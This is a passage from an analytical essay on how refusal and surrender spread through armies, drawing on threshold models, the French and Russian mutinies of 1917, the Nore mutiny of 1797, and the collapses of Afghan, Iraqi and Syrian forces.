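A refusal that other soldiers can see, such as the mutiny of a Tunisian police unit in 2011, may show them that their colleagues are unhappy and that refusing is possible. Lupu's article suggests that human rights advocates should publicise such cases. According to *Functionaries of Repression* (2025), a working paper using Russian data, officials can defy an order to repress a protest and claim that the protest was uncontrollable. This protects the official, but his colleagues may never learn that he refused, which would leave them no example to follow.

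Public news, such as word of Gorbachev's inaction in 1989, influences people more than its accuracy alone would justify, because everyone knows that others have heard it too. Tyson and Smith add that to secure its adherents' support, a regime has to convince its opponents as well as its adherents that it is strong, because the adherents are trying to guess what the opponents will do. Kuran recounts that during the Iranian revolution of 1978–79, Ayatollah Khomeini told his followers not to attack the soldiers, and he spread the message that the army sympathized with the crowds. Soldiers who heard this had reason to think that their comrades might not shoot.

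A commander's silence can have a similar effect. If a regiment expects orders at dawn and has heard nothing by noon, every soldier knows that the others have noticed too. Kuran thinks the Shah's wavering over the use of force probably encouraged people to join the opposition, because they took it for weakness.

Rulers also try to control what their soldiers hear. Lupu mentions the housing complex that Bashar al-Assad built for Syrian officers in a suburb of Damascus, which could keep outside messages from reaching them. Cutting communications stops a company from learning that others have refused, but also from learning that they are still obeying. Isolation therefore probably helps the ruler if the soldiers already expected others to obey, and harms him if they already suspected a collapse.

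Harsher punishment makes soldiers less willing to refuse. In the example without guilt, doubling the penalty from 10 to 20 lowers the chance of regime survival below which the soldier refuses from 37.5% to 23%. But a ruler can punish mutineers only if he survives the mutiny, a point *Reputation and Risk in Regimes* (2024) makes about revolts in general. Threats are therefore least convincing when the ruler most needs them. Speed may matter more than severity. A ruler who arrests the officers of one company before the others see it refuse can stop the refusals from spreading, but after fifty refusals he may have nobody left to make the arrests.

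### Can these models be tested?

Thresholds are never visible, so an analyst can explain any outcome afterwards. He can attribute an army's collapse to an unbroken chain of thresholds, and a mutiny by one company alone to a gap in the chain. A model with two equilibria makes it even easier to explain any outcome this way.

In *The Authoritarian Wager*, the political scientists Slantchev and Matush (2016) object that cascade models also ignore the ruler's own choices. In their view, repression collapsed in Eastern Europe in 1989 because governments chose not to order it. East German and Czechoslovak forces dispersed demonstrators when ordered to, and Soviet troops fired on protesters in Lithuania. This casts doubt on Dworschak's treatment of East Germany as a case of mass defection. But it doesn't refute Dragu and Lupu, since the governments may have held back for fear that their forces would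 refuse. The forces that did receive orders may have been those their rulers trusted most.

Granovetter accepts that his threshold model is in effect false if most thresholds are 0% or 100%, because then people don't respond to one another. He borrows an example from Max Weber, in which people in the street all put up umbrellas when it starts to rain. Soldiers who mutinied only because of unpaid wages would likewise be responding to the same problem, not to one another.

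Granovetter also suggests measuring thresholds by the order in which people act. He admits that this is circular on its own, but an analyst can relate the thresholds to people's backgrounds and then predict what a different group will do. David Dozier tried this in 1977 with records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. He fitted the model to 18 villages and used it to predict adoption in the other five. The model did worse than standard methods when background traits explained less than half the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained more than half, with many predictions almost entirely accurate. Granovetter warns that this was not a true forecast, because some of the traits could not have been measured in advance.

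A historian could do the same with garrisons, estimating thresholds from one mutiny and predicting which units would keep obeying in the next. This would be a demanding test, since Granovetter expects thresholds to change with the situation. A more practical test would compare units that heard of refusals elsewhere with similar units that did not. Battle records like those of Todd Lehmann and Yuri Zhukov may allow this comparison for surrender. Both groups should refuse at about the same rate if a shared grievance explains the refusals, while the uninformed units should mostly keep obeying if contagion does.

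That comparison could miss soldiers who refuse because they expect others to, without having heard of any actual refusal. False rumours may be the best way to detect them. If a regiment wrongly hears that the neighbouring garrison has mutinied, its pay, its officers and the state of the war have not changed. Any increase in refusals would have to come from what the soldiers believe about each other.

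## Do mutiny and surrender spread from unit to unit in war?

In April 1865, near the end of the American Civil War, eight Confederate generals and 7,700 of their soldiers surrendered at Sailor's Creek in Virginia. *Until the Bitter End?* (Lehmann and Zhukov 2017) gives this as an example of surrender spreading through an army, because other Confederate troops had given up earlier in the same campaign. But the men were also hungry and retreating from a much larger army, so they might have surrendered even if nobody had done so before them.

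Units that fail one after another may be copying each other, or the same hardship may be wearing them all down. The order in which they fail can help distinguish the two, because news takes time to travel, but it can also mislead. A victorious enemy may reach one town on Monday and the next on Wednesday, and the two garrisons may surrender in that order even if the second never heard about the first. Comparing units that had heard of an earlier failure with equally strained units that had not would avoid this problem, but armies rarely record who had heard what.

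### Surrender in 82 wars

Lehmann and Zhukov looked for contagion in wars between states from 1939 to 2011. Using encyclopedias of warfare, they listed 597 battles from 82 wars and recorded how many soldiers each army lost as prisoners to each opponent. They then tested whether an army surrendered more heavily after more surrenders earlier in the same war. In simplified form, their model is:

y = bW + controls + fixed effects

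Here y is the logarithm of the number of soldiers who surrender. W adds up the surrenders in earlier battles, giving more weight to recent battles or, in a second version, to nearby ones. The controls include the size of the battle and which side attacked. The fixed effects remove the effect of anything constant about an army, a war or a season, such as the harshness of an army's discipline if it never changed. The coefficient b would be zero if earlier surrenders did not help predict later ones.

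Earlier surrenders predicted later ones. When recent surrenders in the same army were one standard deviation higher, surrenders in the current battle were 0.27 standard deviations higher on the logarithmic scale. For recent surrenders by other armies fighting the same enemy, the figure was 0.24. With the controls added, the two figures fall to 0.21 and 0.12. Lehmann and Zhukov also simulated a Soviet army in an average summer battle of the Second World War. The model predicts about 69,000 prisoners if no Soviet soldiers had surrendered recently, and about 297,000 if 300,000 had, roughly as many as at Smolensk in 1941. The journal version, *Until the Bitter End?* (2018), draws the same conclusion for the same period.

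A general's surrender also seems to encourage others to surrender. Soldiers surrendered in larger numbers after senior officers of their own army had done so, perhaps because a general who has surrendered can't punish others for it. Generals were also more likely to surrender if other generals had.

The pattern depends on whether the enemy had ratified the Geneva Conventions on the treatment of prisoners. When it had, one more standard deviation of earlier surrenders in the same army went with 0.22 to 0.31 standard deviations more in the current battle. When it had not, which was about 30% of cases, Lehmann and Zhukov found no discernible effect. This makes sense if soldiers copy a surrender only when they expect to survive it. But Lehmann and Zhukov call the evidence tentative, and the difference is clear only for surrenders in the soldiers' own army, not for those in other armies fighting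 the same enemy.

They also report that regime type, conscription and national power explain almost none of the variation between battles. For regime type, this is partly because a country's form of government rarely changes during a war, so the fixed effects absorb much of its influence. Regime type can't explain why an army holds in one battle and gives up in the next, but democracies and dictatorships might still differ in how readily their soldiers surrender overall.

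### Copying, or just losing?

Soldiers in a losing army might surrender in battle after battle simply because they keep losing. Lehmann and Zhukov tested this by replacing earlier surrenders in the model with earlier casualties and, separately, with the ratio of enemy losses to the army's own. Neither clearly predicted surrender, and even the top of the plausible range for casualties in the same army (0.13) is well below the 0.21 for surrenders. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, but casualties are a poor measure of hopelessness, since a surrounded army may lose few men while its food and ammunition run out.

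A more serious doubt is that the link may reflect conditions that worsen during a war, rather than contagion. If soldiers were reacting to news, recent surrenders should count much more than old ones. In the best-fitting version of the time-weighted model, they count about the same, so W is close to a running total of everyone who has surrendered in the war so far. That total rises as the war goes on, and hunger, exhaustion and the expectation of defeat may rise with it. The fixed effects cannot separate these from contagion, because they remove only what stays constant. When Lehmann and Zhukov gave recent battles more weight, the link remained but was weaker.

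Japan's record in the Second World War shows why it is hard to tell whether surrender spreads. Early in the war, Japanese forces inflicted more losses than they suffered, and few of their soldiers surrendered. From late 1943 they suffered more losses than they inflicted, and surrenders rose. Soldiers who surrendered later may have been following those who surrendered earlier, or all of them may have been responding to the same worsening war.

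More than half of the records also lack a figure for prisoners. If historians are more likely to count prisoners after a mass surrender, the remaining records will overrepresent such battles. The study is good evidence that surrenders cluster within wars, but weaker evidence that one surrender causes the next.

### The French army in 1917

By early 1917 nearly a million French soldiers had died in the First World War, according to Connexions' *French Army Mutinies (1917)*. The French commander-in-chief, General Robert Nivelle, was convinced he could break through the German line between Soissons and Reims, along a ridge called the Chemin des Dames. Chemins de mémoire's *1917* describes a plan involving 54 divisions, more than 5,300 guns and 128 tanks. General Philippe Pétain was among those who doubted it would work. The attack began on 16 April and soon became a series of costly assaults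 that gained very little ground. On 17 April, groups of soldiers began refusing orders.

Most of the mutineers refused to go back into the front line. According to *Chemin des Dames/Mutinies*, soldiers typically refused together when their officers ordered them up to the trenches, then went to open ground to demonstrate. Nobody demonstrated in the front line. The men objected to futile attacks, bad food and cancelled leave. The Independent judges that most would have returned to the trenches if the Germans had attacked, and almost all did fight again. Their generals could therefore still count on them for defence, but not for another offensive.

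Historians disagree about the scale of the mutinies. Chemin des Dames (2017), the battlefield's website, gives 59,000 to 88,000 mutineers in 68 infantry divisions, with about a third of divisions unaffected. *Chemin des Dames/Mutinies* puts the number at 25,000 to 30,000, in nearly half of all divisions. Even the highest figure averages fewer than 1,300 mutineers per affected division, and a French division had well over 10,000 men, so most soldiers in those divisions never joined in.

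The sources also make disobedience look more collective than it was. The historian André Loez's list of the refusals, hosted by Horizon 14-18, leaves out cases involving only one soldier, so we can't use it to count the men who were refusing on their own at the same time.

At first sight, Loez's figures suggest that the refusals spread between units, rather than all being caused by the failed offensive. Kaufmann (2011), in *André Loez 14-18 Les refus de la guerre*, reports that of 85 units touched by mutiny, only 22 had taken part in the opening attack. Nineteen were fully at rest and eight were in a quiet sector. The 5th Infantry Division, which had one of the most spectacular mutinies, was in reserve. WWI Today describes a movement that started on 3 May in some of the regiments with the heaviest losses and then spread to 16 army corps.

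News travelled largely by rumour. According to a review of Loez's book in La Vie des idées (2010), mutinies usually broke out when soldiers expected an attack or a return to the trenches, or heard rumours of another mutiny. The soldiers used small clues to work out what was coming, and these tended to confirm their fears.

However, a regiment at rest was also in the best position to mutiny, because its men were together, away from the German guns, and waiting for an order to go back. They could dread that order without another regiment's example. The geography of the mutinies is ambiguous too. Chemin des Dames notes that the front west of Soissons was untouched by mutiny, but Nivelle had attacked east of the town, so the quiet stretch was far from both the failed offensive and the mutineers. Mutinies also broke out in the Russian and Italian armies in 1917, and Kaufmann (2017), in *Mise au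 point historiographique sur les mutineries de 1917*, places them alongside strikes and protests over prices. The strain of a long war probably explains more of that resemblance than French soldiers copying Italian ones.

Some refusals before the mutinies of 1917 had not spread, even though soldiers were already denouncing useless attacks. In April 1916 one company refused to return to the Chemin des Dames, and the army executed four of its soldiers. Later that year soldiers at Verdun disobeyed collectively, and military courts had seven of them shot. Loez thinks the difference in 1917 was a rapid series of events that made soldiers feel able to act. This resembles threshold models, in which soldiers' behavior can change suddenly while their grievances hardly change.

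### How the French mutinies ended

Pétain replaced Nivelle on 15 May. Four days later he issued a directive meant to end the mutinies, and assured the soldiers he would not squander their lives. The army then stayed largely on the defensive until the summer of 1918, so the men no longer received the order they had most objected to.

Pétain also punished the mutineers, though less harshly than legend has it. The army executed about 30 soldiers, a number that Connexions describes as disputed, and courts gave almost 3,000 others lesser sentences, according to The Independent. The army had executed more men than that for cowardice in 1914, and again in 1915. Pétain also had troops he could rely on. According to the encyclopedia article *1917 French Army mutinies*, the heavy artillery and the mounted cavalry stayed out of the revolt and supplied detachments to round up deserters. The infantry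 had borne most of the casualties, so these branches had less to be angry about.

The last collective refusal came on 27 January 1918, eight months after the directive. Concessions, punishment and the end of the big offensives came so close together that it is hard to say which did most to stop the mutinies. The soldiers' restraint probably helped, since they had asked for things that a French government could grant without losing the war.

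### The Russian army in 1917

Russian soldiers had also suffered enormous losses by 1917, and many were at first willing to defend their trenches but not to attack. But the Petrograd garrison's mutiny in February had already helped bring down the Tsar, and the Provisional Government that replaced him never fully controlled the army. The Petrograd Soviet, a council of workers' and soldiers' deputies, told the garrison to elect committees and to obey the government's military orders only if they did not conflict with the Soviet's own. Committees soon appeared throughout the army. Unlike the French mutineers, who had to improvise demonstrations in fields, Russian soldiers could use these standing committees to learn what other regiments had decided.

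Unlike Pétain, the Provisional Government then launched a new offensive in the summer. After some early gains, many units refused to go on, and a German counter-attack turned the retreat into a rout. The government restored the death penalty at the front, but officers often couldn't find soldiers to enforce it. By the end of the year men were leaving for home in huge numbers.

The contrast with France suggests that a mutiny is easier to stop while a commander can still punish soldiers and make promises they will believe. But the two countries differed in many other ways. Most Russian soldiers were peasants, for instance, and villagers at home were dividing up the landlords' estates, so a soldier who wanted a share had a reason to desert regardless of what other regiments did.

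### Two mutinies in one navy

The British navy had two mutinies within weeks of each other in 1797, which allows a closer comparison. Pfaff, Hechter and Corcoran explain in *The Problem of Solidarity in Insurgent Collective Action* (2016) that sailors' general rates of pay had not risen since 1652 and that prices were climbing fast. On 16 April the crews of 16 large warships at Spithead, an anchorage off Portsmouth, refused to put to sea. No crew broke away over the next month, and by 15 May the sailors had won their demands and a royal pardon.

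The second mutiny, at the Nore in the Thames estuary, clearly owed something to the first. Sailors from the Nore had visited Spithead. They formed a committee on 6 May and seized the flagship, the *Sandwich*, on 12 May. Crews on several nearby ships followed at once. Around the end of the month, about a dozen ships from the Yarmouth squadron joined them, even though officers there had read out the terms of the Spithead settlement. The grievances that sailors at both anchorages shared don't alone explain the visits, or why the Nore delegates demanded every concession the government had made at Spithead and several more.

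Some crews joined under threat. On about half a dozen ships, the mutineers were so weak that they needed the *Sandwich*'s guns to persuade the rest of the crew. When the officer in charge of the *Swan* refused to let three men from a boat come aboard, they told him that the *Sandwich* would blow his ship out of the water. An analyst who saw only the dates when each ship joined would probably mistake this coercion for imitation.

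The leaders then had to stop crews from leaving. They made every sailor swear an oath of loyalty to the mutiny. A sailor who had sworn it could be hanged whatever he did next, so he had a reason to hope the mutiny would win. The leaders also flogged loyalists and fired on ships that tried to escape. They hid the Spithead settlement and the pardon from the crews, or called the settlement a fraud.

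Pfaff and colleagues used ships' logs to trace how long each of the 33 ships held out. They estimated how different conditions changed the daily risk that a ship still in the mutiny would leave it. Once officers had read the pardon to a crew, that risk was 2.8 times as high. Each ship that had already left raised it by about 17%, and in a separate version of the model, each ship that had left the day before raised it by about 42%. Ships with more active mutineers held out longer, though in two of the three versions of the model this result falls just short of statistical significance. Crews with more Irish sailors left sooner, contrary to the common claim that Irish militancy kept the mutiny going.

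The 17% figure has the same weakness as Lehmann and Zhukov's running total. The number of ships that had left could only grow, and over the same period food ran short and the government set up gun batteries on the shore, so crews may have been responding to those pressures rather than to earlier departures. Shortages that build up over weeks explain the effect of the previous day's departures less convincingly. But 13 ships left on one day, presumably when the whole mutiny was collapsing, and a few days like that could account for much of that effect.

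The crews that heard the pardon were not a random selection either. Pfaff and colleagues found no pattern in the timing of the readings that would explain their result. But the first two ships to leave, the *Clyde* and the *San Fiorenzo*, had unusually contented crews, and the mutineers had not confined their captains. When the *Clyde*'s captain read out the pardon, his men gave three cheers. Captains who were free to address their crews probably had crews that were already willing to listen.

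Even so, the Nore comes closer than the French mutinies to a comparison of informed and uninformed units. The ships lay in the same estuary and faced the same government, and those whose crews had not heard of the pardon tended to stay in the mutiny longer. But the most important news was about the government's offer, and only partly about what other crews were doing. Any sailor on deck could see ships leave, and these departures made crews doubt one another. Contagion thus helped bring ships into the mutiny and later helped end their part in it.

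### How far refusal spreads, and what stops it

Refusal seems to spread most easily among people who do the same job and have the same complaints. It spread from one anchorage to another in the British navy, and probably from one infantry regiment to another in France, but the French cavalry and heavy artillery did not join. Pétain therefore needed only a few loyal detachments to restore order. Armies sometimes collapse almost entirely, as the Russian army did in 1917 and the Afghan army in 2021, but more often a large part of the force never joins in.

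Threats alone can make a mutiny harder to end. At the Nore, the government's hostility at first bound the sailors to their leaders, because only a victory seemed likely to save them from the gallows. The pardon weakened the mutiny by giving each crew a way out of its own. (Some armies have tried the opposite and posted blocking detachments behind their own troops to stop them from retreating.)

Concessions have drawbacks too. The settlement at Spithead ended one mutiny, but it gave the sailors at the Nore a list of demands that the government had already met. By then the government was determined to concede nothing more.

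What soldiers learn about a mutiny may matter as much as whether they hear of it. In the mathematical appendix to their study, Lehmann and Zhukov consider a soldier who learns that some of his comrades gave up and that the army held anyway. He should conclude that the army is stronger than he had thought, and be less likely to give up himself. If he also learns that a large number gave up, he may conclude the opposite. A commander who has contained a mutiny would therefore want his soldiers to know that it failed, but not how many took part. The French authorities kept the 1917 mutinies secret, and the full extent came out only decades later.

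Time also helped the authorities. The Nore mutiny took more than two weeks to reach the Yarmouth squadron, and it held together for about a month before the leaders submitted. Pétain had months to win back his army, largely because the mutinies stayed behind the lines and the troops already in the trenches kept defending them against the Germans.

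## Why do whole armies collapse within days?

The Afghan government had almost no time to save its army in August 2021, when the Taliban took 33 of the country's 34 provinces in ten days. In June 2014, Iraqi forces lost Mosul, Iraq's second-biggest city, in four days. The Syrian army collapsed in twelve days in late 2024.

An army may collapse within days because its units share a common cause of failure, such as the loss of air support, or because failure spreads from one unit to the next. The enemy may also have made separate deals with local commanders, offering to spare each man's life, and perhaps pay him, if he gives up his post. Of these explanations, separate deals come closest to independent failure, because each commander can accept or refuse for his own reasons.

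### Afghanistan, 2021

The Afghan army and police relied on the United States for air support, supplies and repairs. In February 2020 the US government agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its troops and contractors, and in April 2021 President Biden announced that the withdrawal would be finished by September. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a US government watchdog, investigated the collapse that followed. Its interim report, *Collapse of the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2022), called the decision to withdraw the single most important factor. The final version, *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), drops that phrase but still lists the withdrawal first among the short-term causes. It adds that the failure to build a self-sufficient force had created the conditions for the collapse long before.

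The withdrawal hurt units all over the country. US airstrikes fell from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, and almost half of the 2020 strikes came before the agreement. The Afghan air force was too small to make up the difference, and between April and June 2021 it lost three-quarters of the contractors who maintained its aircraft. They had been able to repair a Black Hawk helicopter within 24 hours, but after they left, damaged Black Hawks went to Dubai for weeks or months. General Sami Sadat, who commanded the army's 215th Corps in Helmand province, told SIGAR that 60% of the Black Hawks were out of action within months.

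The Taliban had cut many of the roads, so an outpost could run out of food or ammunition if a helicopter was grounded. In one district of Ghazni province, soldiers surrounded for a week were drinking rainwater, and they held out for an hour and a half when the Taliban attacked. Many soldiers and police had not been paid for months. They had also seen the Americans as protection against heavy losses and a way to make the government pay them. These conditions were enough to make the men think of giving up, even if they had not heard of another garrison's surrender.

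Yet the shock can't explain the timing by itself, because most of the airstrikes had stopped almost a year and a half before the provincial capitals fell. In between, the Taliban privately negotiated surrenders. In May 2021, 26 outposts and bases in four provinces surrendered this way. Taliban committees telephoned commanders or sent village elders to talk to them. In Laghman province, talks over seven outposts lasted ten days, with different elders negotiating with each outpost's commander. At least 120 soldiers and police handed over their weapons and received safe passage to the provincial centre.

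These commanders decided separately, and some refused even to speak to the negotiators, but their decisions weren't independent. The elders could tell every outpost that no reinforcements were coming, and the withdrawal had made this true nearly everywhere. Local deals with the Taliban had existed for years, often as temporary ceasefires, but surrenders multiplied only after the US agreement and as Taliban victories mounted. In the battalion model's terms, the agreement raised every commander's chance of giving up, and each then made his own choice.

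There is also some evidence that collapse spreads from one unit to another. A former senior official told SIGAR that unpaid police would accept the Taliban's offer of travel money and leave their posts. Soldiers nearby assumed that the police had made a deal and that they themselves would be butchered, so they ran as well. The Taliban also publicised its captures on social media, which made its next threat more believable. In the border district of Spin Boldak, a resident recalled that some policemen fought on because they didn't know their commanders had made a deal. The Taliban told them over loudspeakers that their commanders had already surrendered.

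SIGAR took much of this from former Afghan officials, who had reasons to blame the Americans or President Ashraf Ghani, and the US defence and state departments denied it access to their staff. Its account of the last day is probably less open to dispute. On 14 August a squadron commander arrived in Kabul with 12 attack helicopters and 17 pilots, ready to defend the city. Ghani fled the next day. The helicopters still worked, but the pilots no longer had a government to defend, and according to the commander, anyone who could fly an aircraft then left for Tajikistan or Uzbekistan.

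### Mosul, June 2014

The garrison in Mosul was also short of troops, weapons, ammunition and air support. According to a Reuters reconstruction of the city's fall (Parker, Coles and Salman, 2014), the army had moved infantry, armour and tanks to Anbar province, where more than 6,000 soldiers had died and another 12,000 had deserted. One police battalion in Mosul had a single machine gun, while the attackers, a militant group called Islamic State (IS), had one on each of their pickup trucks. Western air strikes on IS began only after the city was lost. Soldiers told Hendawi and Abdul-Zahra (2014) that nobody had answered their pleas for more ammunition. Many officers also stole from their soldiers, according to a former US official.

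Even so, the defence lasted more than three days. IS convoys shot their way into the city before dawn on 6 June, and the local commander, General Mahdi Gharawi, tried to confine them to the western districts. The next day two higher-ranking generals from Baghdad took charge. Kurdish leaders offered to send fighters, but Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki refused. At about 4:30 p.m. on 9 June a water tanker packed with explosives blew up at a police post by the Tigris, and the western line soon gave way.

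That evening the two generals told Gharawi they were withdrawing across the river, and moved their headquarters to a base on the eastern edge of the city. Soldiers who saw their convoy assumed the generals had fled. Within a couple of hours most of the Second Division had deserted the eastern half of Mosul, although there had been little fighting there.

This is better evidence of contagion than anything in the Afghan record. The division's pay, weapons and enemy were the same at midnight as at nine o'clock, but its soldiers now believed that their commanders had gone. Both generals did leave Mosul that night, but slightly later. An engineer might still call the convoy a common cause, because one event affected thousands of men.

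However, this evidence comes largely from Gharawi, who was facing a possible death sentence for losing the city, and from the provincial governor, who had quarrelled with him but had just as much reason to blame Baghdad. The soldiers in the east may also have been reacting to the collapse of the western line a few hours earlier.

There is little sign of local bargains with the enemy at Mosul. Some of the local police joined IS, but Parker and colleagues describe no negotiated surrenders. IS then advanced to within 95 miles of Baghdad in two days, and four Iraqi divisions collapsed. Some of the fleeing soldiers ran from one post to the next and found that gunmen had already taken it. Contagion isn't needed to explain their flight, since the enemy was moving faster than they were.

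### Syria, November and December 2024

The Syrian army had about half a million men when the civil war began in 2011. By 2020, after years of deaths and desertions, it had about 130,000, according to Reuters' *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria*. President Bashar al-Assad's government then shrank the army further by discharging nearly 25,000 reservists between 2023 and May 2024, as it tried to replace conscripts with volunteers. Many men also avoided conscription, including more than 30,000 from Assad's own Alawite community.

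Those who remained were miserable. Their last salary was worth little more than $20, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Disintegration of Assad's Army*. Commanders sold long periods of leave, which kept the soldiers who couldn't pay at the front for months. The fortified positions facing the rebels in Idlib province were reasonably well supplied but had far too few men.

The army was also losing its allies. Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for Assad, had pulled out many of its fighters after its war with Israel. Iranian officers began moving out of their headquarters in Aleppo on 20 November. When the rebels attacked west of the city on 27 November, the Russian advisers left in a hurry. Russian aircraft carried out some strikes in the following days, but most did not target the advancing rebels.

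It is tempting to conclude that the army fell because its allies left. Syria Revisited's *The Slow Collapse of the Syrian Army*, an analysis written during the offensive, offers a useful comparison. For eight days in early 2020, Turkish aircraft and artillery pounded Syrian forces in Idlib while Russia gave them little fire support. More than 400 soldiers died, including the entire command room of one brigade, but the lines largely held. So losing Russian air support did not by itself make the army run. (The soldiers of 2020 could still expect the Russians to come back, however, and they had more comrades beside them.)

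One change came in 2018, when the Russians persuaded the Syrian army to keep its commanders further back. Nearly 800 officers ranked lieutenant colonel or above had died in the first three years of the war, many of them at the front. When the attack came in 2024, no regiment or brigade commander from the front west of Aleppo was among those killed in the first three days. Syria Revisited concludes that each platoon and company had to decide for itself whether to stay.

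These separate decisions added up to a collapse even though no one coordinated them. The front's 47th Regiment had fallen by midday on 27 November, and the 102nd soon followed. A senior officer told New Lines Magazine that the loss of a single hill set off rumours of a full-scale offensive, and that troops under attack from drones then abandoned more than 40 miles of front. This looks like contagion, but the only source is the officer, who was unnamed and hoping for a pardon from the new government. Ynet's *Corruption and dependence on Iran and Hezbollah*, however, retells a Reuters interview with a conscript who saw other groups of soldiers leaving their outposts only after he had left his own. At least some of these men were responding to the same situation rather than copying one another.

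Contagion probably mattered more after Aleppo fell on 29 November. The loss of the city without a major fight shocked the rest of the army, and troops then learned that their leaders had no plan. The high command had put all units on alert and threatened to punish anyone who failed to fight. But Reuters reports that some units were told to decide for themselves what to do, or to retreat to Homs. Sayigh (2024), in *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, argues that the loss of foreign help doesn't fully explain why the senior command stopped trying to form new lines and became completely passive.

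Local bargains in Syria were mostly between soldiers and their own officers, over leave and bribes. Some commanders acted alone, including a brigadier whom the government arrested for withdrawing his brigade without permission. The rebels treated prisoners fairly well, which in The New Arab's view encouraged others to defect. The Taliban held talks with each outpost, whereas the Syrian rebels' reputation for treating prisoners well could influence any soldier who heard of it.

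### Soldiers who were never there

All three governments had fewer soldiers than they thought. In Iraq, "ghost soldiers" paid their officers half their salaries and stayed at home. In Afghanistan, commanders kept dead men, deserters and invented soldiers on the payroll and pocketed their wages. The table gives some of the figures that officials, officers and soldiers reported.

| Force | On the rolls, or believed to be present | Actually present | Share present |
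| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Afghan army and police, 2021 | 300,000 | 60,000 at most | 20% at most |
| Afghan Local Police | 17,000 | 6,000 | 35% |
| Police defending Kandahar City | 14,000 | 700 | 5% |
| Soldiers and police in Mosul | 25,000 | 10,000 at most | 40% at most |
| Army brigade on Mosul's first line of defence | 2,500 | 500 | 20% |
| Syrian outpost near Idlib | 9 | 3 | 33% |

The first row is the most doubtful. It comes from Khalid Payenda, Afghanistan's last finance minister, who said at least 80% of the force were ghosts. Other officials insisted that a computerised pay system had largely solved the problem in the army. When SIGAR checked 175,195 of that system's records, it found duplicate or invalid identity numbers in fewer than 5%. But a valid number shows only that a man exists, and during the pandemic nobody went to the bases to check that he was there. SIGAR concludes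 that the true strength is unknown. Estimates for Mosul vary too. Knipp (2014), in *Iraq's phantom army*, wrote of 60,000 soldiers surrendering to about 1,200 fighters, but Reuters counted far fewer soldiers and police than that, even on paper.

Inflated troop rolls make a collapse look larger than it was. If Mosul had 10,000 defenders in June 2014 instead of the 25,000 listed, then 15,000 of the soldiers who seemed to flee were already absent. An analyst who counted them as deserters would greatly overestimate how many soldiers failed together that week.

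Ghost soldiers also weakened the real ones, because 500 men can't hold a line meant for 2,500, however loyal they are. Thousands of small private bargains between soldiers and their officers had thus left units across the army with the same weakness.

### The units that kept fighting

Six of the seven Afghan army corps had surrendered or dissolved by the time Ghani fled. The 215th Corps in Helmand fought for two more days, until it received orders to stop. So the corps' failures were not perfectly correlated, but we can't estimate how strong the correlation was from a single collapse.

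The 215th Corps had collapsed in 2015, so there was little reason to expect it to be the most reliable. It lasted longer in 2021 partly because the army's leaders expected Helmand to fall first and sent reinforcements there. They thought they could control the north, which had resisted the Taliban strongly since the 1990s, but the Taliban captured seven northern provinces in five days.

Choosing commanders for their loyalty to the president did not help. Ghani feared a coup, and by 2021 he had replaced almost all the corps commanders, often with members of his own ethnic group. According to Sadat, the first of them to surrender with all his equipment was a general who owed his post to close family ties with Ghani. Such coup-proofing probably gave soldiers less reason to trust their officers.

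The Afghan commandos were better than the regular army for clearer reasons. US special forces had trained them closely for years, and they had helicopters and planned rest between missions. By July 2020 they were carrying out almost all their missions without American troops. But they carried supplies for only 72 hours. As the regular army weakened, its commanders kept them at besieged checkpoints for much longer, and they ran short of food and ammunition. In June 2021 the Taliban surrounded and killed about two dozen of them in the northern province of Faryab. Their training made them less likely than other soldiers to give up, but it could not protect them from a shortage that affected the whole force.

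In Iraq, a former US official told Parker and Ryan that the army was hollow apart from a few standout units, such as the special forces, which had done the hardest fighting. Most of these belonged to the Counter Terrorism Service, a US-trained force that answered to the prime minister instead of the defence ministry and chose its recruits more strictly than the army did. Its separate command and better training probably protected it from some of the problems that ruined the regular divisions, though its soldiers might have held out for other reasons as well.

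Some ordinary units fought on too. Colonel Dhiyab al-Obeidi and 40 policemen were among the last local police resisting in western Mosul when the water tanker exploded. In Syria, the lists of the dead from the first days include many captains, which suggests that they stayed with their men and tried to organise a defence. In both places, officers who stayed seem to have made their men more likely to fight, but this is hard to prove because officers may also be more willing to stay when their men look ready to fight.

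### Why the weakness stayed hidden

These collapses surprised even the attackers. The IS fighters who drove into Mosul hoped to hold one neighbourhood for a few hours. According to Middle East Forum's *Assad's Army*, the speed of the Syrian army's collapse astonished the rebels as much as Assad. In August 2021, Afghan president Ashraf Ghani was still promising to turn the war around within six months.

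Many people below the leadership had known that something was badly wrong. Investigators from Iraq's defence ministry sent their superiors a report on ghost soldiers in 2013, and a sergeant in Mosul said that nothing came of it. Syrian soldiers complained anonymously on Facebook about bribery, hunger and desertion in the regiments that later broke first. Afghan officials were afraid to give Ghani bad news. The last police chief of Wardak province told SIGAR that the interior ministry's strategy was impossible to carry out, "so we had to lie to them".

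American officials also relied on poor measures. They mostly counted what they had supplied and the soldiers they had trained, and didn't measure the will to fight. The highest rating they gave an Afghan unit while handing over responsibility was "independent with advisors", which didn't measure how the unit would perform without advisors.

Even honest reports might not have revealed the danger, because the units had never all needed help at the same time. When the Taliban took the city of Kunduz in 2015, US forces helped retake it within about two weeks, and they intervened again at Ghazni in 2018. Later, the Afghan air force and commandos moved between threatened places.

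Suppose a government has a hundred garrisons, none of which can survive an attack without help, and a reserve with enough helicopters to rescue five a month. If the enemy attacks four garrisons a month for ten years, the reserve saves every one. If the enemy then attacks forty in one month, thirty-five fall. They fall together because they all depend on the same helicopters, and each rescue leaves less help for the others. This happens even if the garrisons are no weaker than before and none has lost heart because another surrendered.

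The Afghan air force flew 491 airstrikes in June 2021, about 16 a day, and flew its aircraft at least 25% past their scheduled maintenance intervals. As more bases came under attack, fewer aircraft were fit to help them. In Syria, by contrast, the army's front near Aleppo had seen no major offensive since March 2020, so a commander who looked only at the recent past would have found no sign that its regiments could all break on the same morning.

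## In an uprising, does an army change sides whole or in pieces?

Soldiers facing a mostly unarmed crowd are in less danger than soldiers under attack, so they have less reason to run and can often wait a few days to see what the rest of the army does. The ruler's survival may depend on what they decide. *Coup-proofing and Desertion* (Stöver 2021), a master's thesis on Libya, cites Stephan and Chenoweth's estimate that nonviolent campaigns are 46 times more likely to succeed when security forces defect. Part of that difference must come from reverse causation, since soldiers abandon a ruler more readily when he already looks finished.

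In early 2011, protests spread from Tunisia through the Arab world, and six armies responded in very different ways.

| Country | What the army did | What happened to the ruler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tunisia | Did not fight to save the president after police units mutinied | Fled on 14 January 2011 |
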